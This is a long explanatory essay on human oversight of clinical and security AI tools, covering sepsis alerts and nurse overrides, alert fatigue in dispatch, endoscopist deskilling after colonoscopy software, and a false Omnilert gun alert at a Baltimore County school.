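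Wells and Park also listed AI tools from the focus groups and industry and news sources, and sorted them by what they do at work. They left out older scoring tools that award points by fixed rules. They then examined three products closely: Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts; Oxevision, which uses cameras to estimate patients' pulse and breathing; and charting software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. None of the nurses they interviewed used Oxevision.

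The dispute over overrides is clearest with Timpani, a scheduling tool that the hospital company HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedules it posted. He said a team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients need it, that staff get 98 per cent of their shift preferences, and that 16 union members are not a reasonable basis for judging the tool. Both accounts could be true if the power exists but the nurses on the ward don't know who has it or can't reach them.

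A schedule affects whether a nurse has time to check anything, though it does not determine what happens to a patient. In a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, reported in WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), the nurses linked the software to a greater likelihood of understaffed shifts. Palantir, which supplied the platform on which HCA built Timpani, has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

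Hospitals also describe Epic's charting tools more favourably than Susan's night would suggest. According to TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*, nurses at a Florida hospital helped design how they would use one of these tools, which turns their spoken findings into notes. Patients who heard the findings began to ask about them. The hospital did not yet have figures on time saved for nurses. A nurse who notices an error in a note can also correct it before it harms anyone, but she has less time to correct a bad alert about a deteriorating patient.

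### A sepsis alert from score to bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so many American hospitals use software to look for sepsis. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

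Hospitals differ in who receives the alert and what that person may do with it. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes a tool at the University of California San Diego that alerts the emergency nurse, who judges whether the doctor needs to know at once. The hospital chose nurses because they spend the most time with the patient and have at most four patients each, while a doctor may have more than a dozen. Under Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), the ward nurse must notify the doctor or other provider and document having done so. That alert follows fixed rules, so Wells and Park would not count it as AI, but the nurse's duty is much the same.

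Treatment for sepsis then tends to follow a bundle, a set of steps that staff must complete within time limits. The US government measures hospitals on a bundle called SEP-1. It includes blood tests, antibiotics and, for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate (a sign of strained tissues), a set volume of intravenous fluid (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). The long-standing recommendation is 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 2.1 litres for a person of 70 kilograms. Critics argue that some patients' hearts and lungs cannot cope with this fixed volume. Missing one step of the bundle can make the whole case count as non-compliant.

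Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital, refused to give a patient fluids after a sepsis alert. The patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start fluids. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

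The story is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed this patient. But he had physical evidence that contradicted the treatment, and he was willing to disobey a direct instruction. He was also lucky that a doctor was within earshot, because he had no power to order dopamine himself. Otherwise, his refusal would have left a very sick woman untreated while he looked for a doctor.

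The software had only flagged that the woman might have sepsis, and she may well have had it. Of the four stages of automation, it had done the analysis. The hospital's protocol and the charge nurse then turned that analysis into a choice of action. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its product only advises, even when a nurse receives the advice as an order.

The record may not show any of this. A note that the nurse told the doctor about an alert does not show whether she agreed with it. She may have to justify declining a step in the bundle, but she has little to explain if she follows it. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports a survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research in August 2026. Only 38 per cent felt safe overriding AI, and 57 per cent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. About a third said they had become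 less willing to report a near miss. The survey is small, but if nurses don't report near misses, a hospital will also struggle to find out when its software is wrong.

### How often the alerts are right

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, performed worse in independent tests than in Epic's own. Researchers usually measure such a model by how often it gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies and found 0.65.

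Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and performed better than the first version at every site. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

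Nurses experience a model mainly through its alerts, and those were still mostly false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 per cent, so about one in every four to eight patients who set off an alert developed sepsis. The model gave no warning in time for the other 40 per cent of cases. The researchers also had to exclude between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis patients at each site, who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet.

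Those figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can raise the alarm repeatedly. Wong and colleagues also found that sepsis followed a score above the threshold within four hours only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, or one case for every 24 to 69 evaluations. If each evaluation took a nurse ten minutes, finding one case would take 4 to 11.5 hours of nursing. A hospital can cut this work by silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, but then a patient who gets worse in the third hour sets off no new alert.

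Whether a nurse should act on an alert with a 20 per cent chance of being true depends on the action. By the rule given earlier, acting is worthwhile if ignoring a true alert is more than four times as bad as acting on a false one. Going to look at the patient easily passes that test on most wards. Giving two litres of fluid to a patient on dialysis may fail it, and the fluid could harm the patient even if the alert is true. So a hospital can reasonably require nurses to look at the patient while leaving them free to object to the treatment.

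The model may also depend on the nurse more than is clear from its score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists nurses' recorded assessments among the second version's inputs. If a nurse records a worrying change and the score then rises, the alert partly repeats her own observation, so it isn't a fully independent second opinion. In the study by Wong and colleagues, though, the true alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign in the records that clinicians suspected sepsis, so they often did more than repeat what clinicians already suspected.

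Some hospitals have improved sepsis care by backing automated alerts with a team. Nguyen and colleagues describe Telesepsis, which combined automated monitoring, remote consultations and nurses who guided each case. Compliance with SEP-1 rose from 68.4 to 78.3 per cent in five emergency departments. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes might explain some of the rise. Compliance is also an awkward measure of success here because a refusal like Hart's can count as a failure. A hospital that judges its software by compliance will tend to conclude that nurses should override it less.

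### Alert fatigue and the Copenhagen dispatchers

When most alerts are false, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. It leads to under-reliance because true alerts look just like false ones. During a trial of BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, on a cancer ward in California, the nurse Melissa Beebe often followed up on vague alarms without finding a problem. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. His hospital's policy still required staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. In the Black Book survey, 49 per cent of nurses used workarounds to reduce alerts.

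These nurses want more freedom to dismiss alerts, but people who are free to dismiss alerts will dismiss some correct ones. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that measured this at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre, where 70 per cent of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest paramedics. Software analysed each call and estimated, second by second, whether someone's heart had stopped. When it detected a likely arrest, it showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert in a random half of the calls and only recorded the alert in the other half.

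The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, even though the software raised its alert about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. In 22 cases, a dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still did not recognise the arrest.

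The trial was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Its designers had planned for a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the gain could have been only 9.5 points. The trial therefore does not rule out a small benefit. The 22 missed arrests are harder to dismiss, since dispatchers would have caught all of them by following the alert.

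Blomberg and colleagues did not test why dispatchers ignored the software. The volume of alerts probably did not cause alert fatigue, even though only 17.8 per cent of them were true. The centre's dispatchers saw about 2,600 alerts in 16 months, or roughly five a day between them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts, so the dispatchers may have distrusted it.

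The dispatchers' scepticism was also reasonable. If they had obeyed every alert, shown and hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 (2.7 per cent) more ambulances, or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. This ratio is much worse than you would expect from the 17.8 per cent figure, because dispatchers recognised most of the true cases without help. Obeying every alert still looks worthwhile for medical services if a missed arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless ambulance journey, which seems likely unless ambulances are very scarce.

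Unlike the dispatchers, Hart could examine the patient. A dispatcher hears the same caller as the software and can only ask another question. The treatment Hart refused could also do harm within hours, whereas an ambulance sent by mistake can turn back. For cardiac arrests, there is a good case for sending an ambulance as soon as the software raises an alert and letting the dispatcher cancel it. The trial did not test that arrangement, or whether recognizing the additional cardiac arrests would have saved lives.

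### Contracts and laws

A nurse's right to refuse an AI recommendation is worth little if she can lose her job for using it. The American Nurses Association's 2026 consensus report, as HIT Consultant summarises it, holds that AI must support nurses' judgment and that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. It also names automation bias as a risk to patients. This principle makes nurses responsible for decisions, but a professional association cannot make hospitals give them the authority in practice.

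Oregon and California passed laws in 2025 that help patients know whether they are dealing with a person. Oregon's House Bill 2748 bars AI systems from using the title of nurse, and California's Assembly Bill 489 bars AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Neither law gives nurses the right to decline an AI's recommendation. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

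Unions have tried to fill the gap through contracts. New York nurses won safeguards against AI in a three-year contract after a 41-day strike that began in January 2026. Within months, Thubron reported in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that Montefiore Medical Center had laid off 12 nurses who documented for insurers why patients needed care. The union said that AI software had replaced the nurses in breach of the contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and described the software as a non-clinical program for paperwork. The dispute concerns jobs more than bedside decisions, but it shows that the two sides can quickly disagree about what a safeguard covers.

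A more modest contractual right may have been more useful with the BioButton. Beebe's union contract let her request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the sensors arrived. She asked how quickly nurses had to respond and whether the device would work on different body types, and says she got few clear answers. Managers said it could help detect bleeding in the brain. She pointed out that changes in pulse, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, while slurred speech and drowsiness, which the sensor could not measure, come earlier. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe had identified a basic weakness before the trial began, though the discussion may not have caused the hospital's decision.

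### When hospital leaders distrust the human check

Some hospital leaders doubt that nurses or doctors can be the main protection against bad AI. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says that people "are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough of them. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care adds that doctors will not check every summary and citation an AI produces. He thinks the person matters most when someone must act, for example by giving fluids to a patient an AI flagged as deteriorating. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, quoted in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, calls relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI "an unreliable safety strategy".

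The experiments on nurses and radiologists support them. But finding errors among many plausible outputs is a different task from refusing one treatment because of a catheter under the collarbone. Hart needed to examine his patient, which he would have done anyway, and to be able to refuse the treatment. He did not need to monitor an algorithm. A hospital can accept that its staff will miss many of the software's errors and still protect them when they catch one.

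If vigilance is unreliable, hospitals have to do more of the work before an alert reaches the ward. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across their four sites, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far more false alerts or miss far more cases. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants working nurses involved in such choices. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that a redesign of emergency triage should include a triage nurse as well as a specialist in clinical software.

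Another solution is to have someone else screen the alerts. AONL's *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts* describes a Colorado health system where bedside doctors and nurses used to receive the alerts directly, many of them false. Remote nurses now investigate first and contact the bedside staff only if an alert seems to need action. The health system itself estimates that this saves 375 lives a year. The arrangement spares bedside nurses many interruptions, but the remote nurses, like the participants in Ohio, have to judge patients they cannot examine.

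## Endoscopists' skill after working with AI

Adam Hart could refuse to give the fluids because he knew, without help from software, what a dialysis catheter meant. A worker who loses that kind of skill can still overrule a machine but will seldom know when to. Bainbridge expected skill to fade in people who mostly watch automation work, and colonoscopy is one of the few procedures in which researchers have tried to measure whether AI has this effect.

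In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist steers a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining. She is looking for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a common type that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live image and draws a box around anything that may be a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether to look closer and what to remove.

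When the software draws a box around a possible polyp, the endoscopist can easily check it by steering the scope closer. A polyp the software misses is harder to notice because nothing on the screen marks it. The software can also analyse only what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden until she changes the view.

The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes ten years of Dutch data suggesting that even cancers diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from missed polyps. The detection rate is crude, though, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as one with several large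 ones.

### Four Polish centres, before and after

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial that was already running. Four Polish centres had installed detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, at random. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to it.

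The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before they started using the AI software, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without the software, they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

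The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. That would lower a detection rate of 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

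### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the doctors' workload, could have caused the fall. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived and may have paid less attention to each. The count rose from 795 to 1,382, and the second figure excludes those first 100 procedures at each centre. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

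But the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. It rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. If those patients took appointments previously used for screening, the doctors may have been no busier than before.

The suspension could matter more because it changed which patients came. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that nobody recorded.

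The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Roughly two-thirds of the overall fall therefore came from these five doctors, who had started with a high rate. Centres that started high also fell furthest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which an ordinary three months follows an unusually good three months. That would help explain why some fell more than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the average, and only four endoscopists improved.

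The results from days when the software was on fit the skill-loss explanation least well. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, though this difference could be chance. If they had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the software to make up for it. The lower rate on both kinds of day suggests that something affected every colonoscopy that winter, such as a change in the patients. Alternatively, the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether or not the software was on.

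Even if the software did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. In a letter to the same journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI, as if they were looking for boxes instead of polyps. A habit like that might reverse faster than a lost skill would return, but doctors could still miss adenomas in the meantime.

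### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

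The six experienced doctors scored 28.3 per cent before the software was introduced, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors scored 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent over the same periods. After adjustment, the less experienced doctors were clearly better with the software than before it, but neither group was clearly better or worse after its removal.

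This is the best evidence against lasting skill loss, but doesn't rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much. A doctor who had become careless about polyps smaller than 5 mm would also look unchanged.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline while doctors are using the software and recover after they stop. Neither study tested this idea, though Yuichi Mori worked on both and is well placed to compare them.

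A Japanese study makes it less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also kept alternating between working with and without it. In 4,712 matched procedures, detection without the software did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25 per cent at the start improved, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but pointed out that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that developers of the software were among its authors. Ordinary improvement with practice over the three years could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

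In its reply to letters about the Polish study, the research team calls it hypothesis-generating, which seems right. A large, permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists now looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary decline remains possible. Researchers know least about doctors who have never worked without the software.

### What patients gain while the software is on

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that detection software helps while it is running. Sánchez describes two such trials. The software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in another of 1,058 patients.

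Budzyń and colleagues question how much of this gain is real. If doctors in a trial use the software for only some patients, they may do worse than usual on the rest, which would make the software look better by comparison. In the Polish figures, for example, the rate of 25.3 per cent with the software in the months after installation looks like an improvement on 22.4 per cent without it, but both are below the starting rate.

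A much larger trial at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, largely avoids this problem. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers randomly assigned the software to whole facilities, so doctors in the comparison group did not have it. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 facilities with the software and went from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without it. The software's apparent benefit was therefore not just the result of a decline in the comparison group.

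Some trials have found no such benefit. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports that highly experienced doctors detected no more lesions with AI than without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with the software as without it.

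More detection does not necessarily mean less cancer. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, and doctors using it remove more harmless polyps. HMP Global Learning Network reported more encouraging results from a conference abstract, in which 0.11 per cent of patients in the AI era had developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21 per cent of earlier patients. But other things may have improved between the two periods.

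The harm to patients is also uncertain. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before endoscopists began working with AI to 0.063 after. If the missed adenomas were mostly small, the six-point fall in detection harmed patients less than it first appears. But advanced adenomas are rare, which makes the two rates hard to compare in so few procedures.

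A rough calculation shows when a hospital should worry. Suppose that the software adds 4.2 points to the detection rate when it is on, as at the VA, and that using it takes away 6.0 points when it is off, as it may have done in Poland. If *p* is the share of colonoscopies done with the software on, patients gain on average when

4.2*p* > 6.0(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.59.

The software was on for 53 per cent of the later Polish procedures, which would fall short of the 59 per cent needed. A hospital that always has it on would easily exceed that share, but would see the lost skill only when the equipment failed or the software missed something. The 59 per cent is only an illustration, because the calculation combines figures from very different places.

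Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether losing unaided skill matters, since new instruments have made many old skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answered that AI differs because people have to supervise it over the long term. An algorithm may perform worse as conditions change after its training, and a doctor who cannot find polyps without it would have difficulty noticing the decline.

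### Keeping the ability to work unaided

Doctors most often propose scheduled unaided work to protect their skill. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Bainbridge recommended much the same for process operators. The Polish study offers little support for this approach, because its doctors already did almost half of their procedures without AI. If the software harmed their skill, that much unaided work did not prevent the harm. The Japanese doctors also did much of their work without the software and kept their skill, but nobody knows whether they would have lost it otherwise.

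Unaided work also has a drawback for patients. The VA performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and has decided to buy the software for all its facilities. If it switched the software off for a tenth of those colonoscopies, and the software really adds 4.2 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 1,000 fewer patients a year. Practice on simulators or recorded examinations avoids this problem, though a doctor watching a recording does not practise steering the colonoscope.

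van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Sánchez makes a similar proposal and says that it still needs testing. Tracking cannot prevent a decline, but without it a hospital might see its overall detection rate rise and never learn that its doctors had become worse at working alone.

Tracking a hospital is much easier than tracking a single doctor. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 820 from after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital that judged individuals on so few procedures would mostly be reacting to chance. Testing doctors on a standard set of recordings with known polyps would be quicker, provided that doctors who do well on recordings also do well with patients.

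Training before exposure means doctors learn to find polyps unaided before they receive the software. An editorial on the VA trial, quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that the software could be a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until someone takes it away. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, confirms that trainees find more adenomas with the software on. None of its trials later tested the trainees without the software, so they cannot show whether the trainees had learned anything.

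The Norwegian results do not show when to introduce the software, because every participant had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research which estimated that adequate detection requires experience of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. A training programme could start from such figures, but a test of unaided detection would be better than a fixed number because trainees learn at different speeds.

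Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they benefited most from it. This helps the patients those doctors examine now. Making trainees wait might protect their later patients, but would leave some current patients worse off. A supervisor could reduce this conflict by watching the software's boxes on a second screen while the trainee searches unaided, and pointing out a polyp only after the trainee has passed it. This would apply decide-first design to a moving image and show the trainee what she had missed.

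## The false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

An endoscopist who decides that a box on her screen marks nothing can move the camera on, but when one person judges an alert and another acts on it, the judgment also has to reach the person who acts. On 20 October 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three people correctly cancelled an AI alert about a gun. About 17 minutes later, police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of crisps.

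The alert came from Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches security-camera video for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two rounds of human review. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at what the software flags and forward anything that might be a gun. The school district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

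### From the camera to the officers

Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos that their coach had given them. Omnilert issued its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who works with the schools had reviewed and cancelled it.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

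The principal told state investigators that she had not noticed the cancellation. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

The students' later lawsuit adds details that no court has tested. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports their claim that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of Allen and that the officer forwarded it to the police.

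| Time | Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's monitoring staff | The image the software had flagged | The district's judgment of it |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three reviewers | The alert, which they judged to be false | Any sign that someone would later report it |
| 7:17 | Principal | The image and the video | The cancellation, which she had not noticed |
| 7:17–7:21 | School resource officer | The principal's report and, the students allege, a screenshot | The cancellation |
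| 7:23 | Officers at the school | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | The cancellation |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the boys. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the officers found no weapon, one said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away.

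The officers checked the alert in person, which was itself dangerous. A lift technician who measures a sound brake lining only loses some time, but an officer who approaches a supposed gunman may shoot him if he runs or reaches for his phone. It was safer to find the mistake before the officers set off, and the reviewers had already found it by then.

The reviewers had the right to cancel the alert, and they had the information and time to do it well. But their decision took effect only within the official procedure. The alert was still on other people's phones, and someone called a police officer without going through the reviewers.

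In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. If she had not seen the cancellation, "overrode" is the wrong word, since she did not know there was a decision to reverse. But his question about authority is a good one, because the district's procedure gave her no part in deciding whether to involve the police, yet in practice she could start an armed response with one call. It would also be strange to expect a principal who thinks she has seen a gun to do nothing.

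### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. But the officers who went to the school did not know the alert was false.

Sending an alert to many people makes it less likely that everyone will miss a real gun. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) calls this redundancy. But each additional recipient can also pass on a false alert after the reviewers have cancelled it. Engel claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day, which would be about 4,400 a year. If one in a thousand of these reached the police as a live threat, the county would have about four police responses to false alerts a year.

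The Inspector General also found that someone who zoomed in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal had enlarged the image this way.

The district told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. It could not provide attendance records, so the investigators could not confirm this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

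According to The Banner, the Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. He also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same format, and that senior school staff and the police be trained twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November.

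The app seems more useful than the training, if it shows the cancellation next to the image. The district now tells principals to take any concern directly to its senior officials. But the Kenwood principal had tried to contact the safety staff, so this rule would work only if someone answered. The district could also send principals an alert only after the reviewers had validated it, or if nobody had reviewed it within, say, three minutes. The Kenwood principal would then have received nothing, but a real alert would still reach her if the reviewers were unavailable.

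### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert told reporters that its system had "operated as designed", because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* also quotes Myriam Rodgers, then the district's superintendent, who said the program "did what it was supposed to do", meaning that it had raised an alert for humans to assess.

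This is a fair defence of the software, which nobody expected to be right every time, but not of the whole arrangement. Human review is meant to keep false alerts from leading to armed stops, and here it failed even though the reviewers were quick and correct. The notifications are also part of Omnilert's product, and the Inspector General found that their design could lead someone to miss a cancellation. Omnilert came closer to admitting the problem in its statement about the lawsuit, which said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

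Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The Inspector General had also received complaints that the software flagged students of colour more often than others, but he found that it "did not show any bias". The software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and The Banner reports that it does not take race or gender into account.

Software that ignores race could still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it has more trouble distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand at dusk. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white boys, which a finding about the software cannot show. WMAR-2 News reported that, after the finding came out, Davis still believed the system picked out Black people.

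### How likely a gun was

In their complaint, the students say that the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a gun was present. Past alerts suggest that the probability was far lower. Matthews reports that the monitoring service filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police.

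If both figures apply to the same 10,000 flagged objects, the monitoring staff discard 9,600 and forward 400, of which fewer than four require the police. The chance that police are needed is therefore less than 1 in 2,500 for an object nobody has reviewed, and less than 1 in 100 for a forwarded alert. If a score of 90 per cent meant that the software was right nine times in ten, very few of the forwarded alerts could have scored that high. More likely, the score mainly measures how much an object looks like a gun and takes little account of how rarely anyone holds a gun in front of a school camera.

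That rarity keeps the positive predictive value low even when each camera rarely raises a false alert. The district has connected more than 7,000 cameras to the system. At Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day, an average camera would produce one about every 19 months. A school that tested the software on one camera for a term might conclude that it hardly ever made a mistake.

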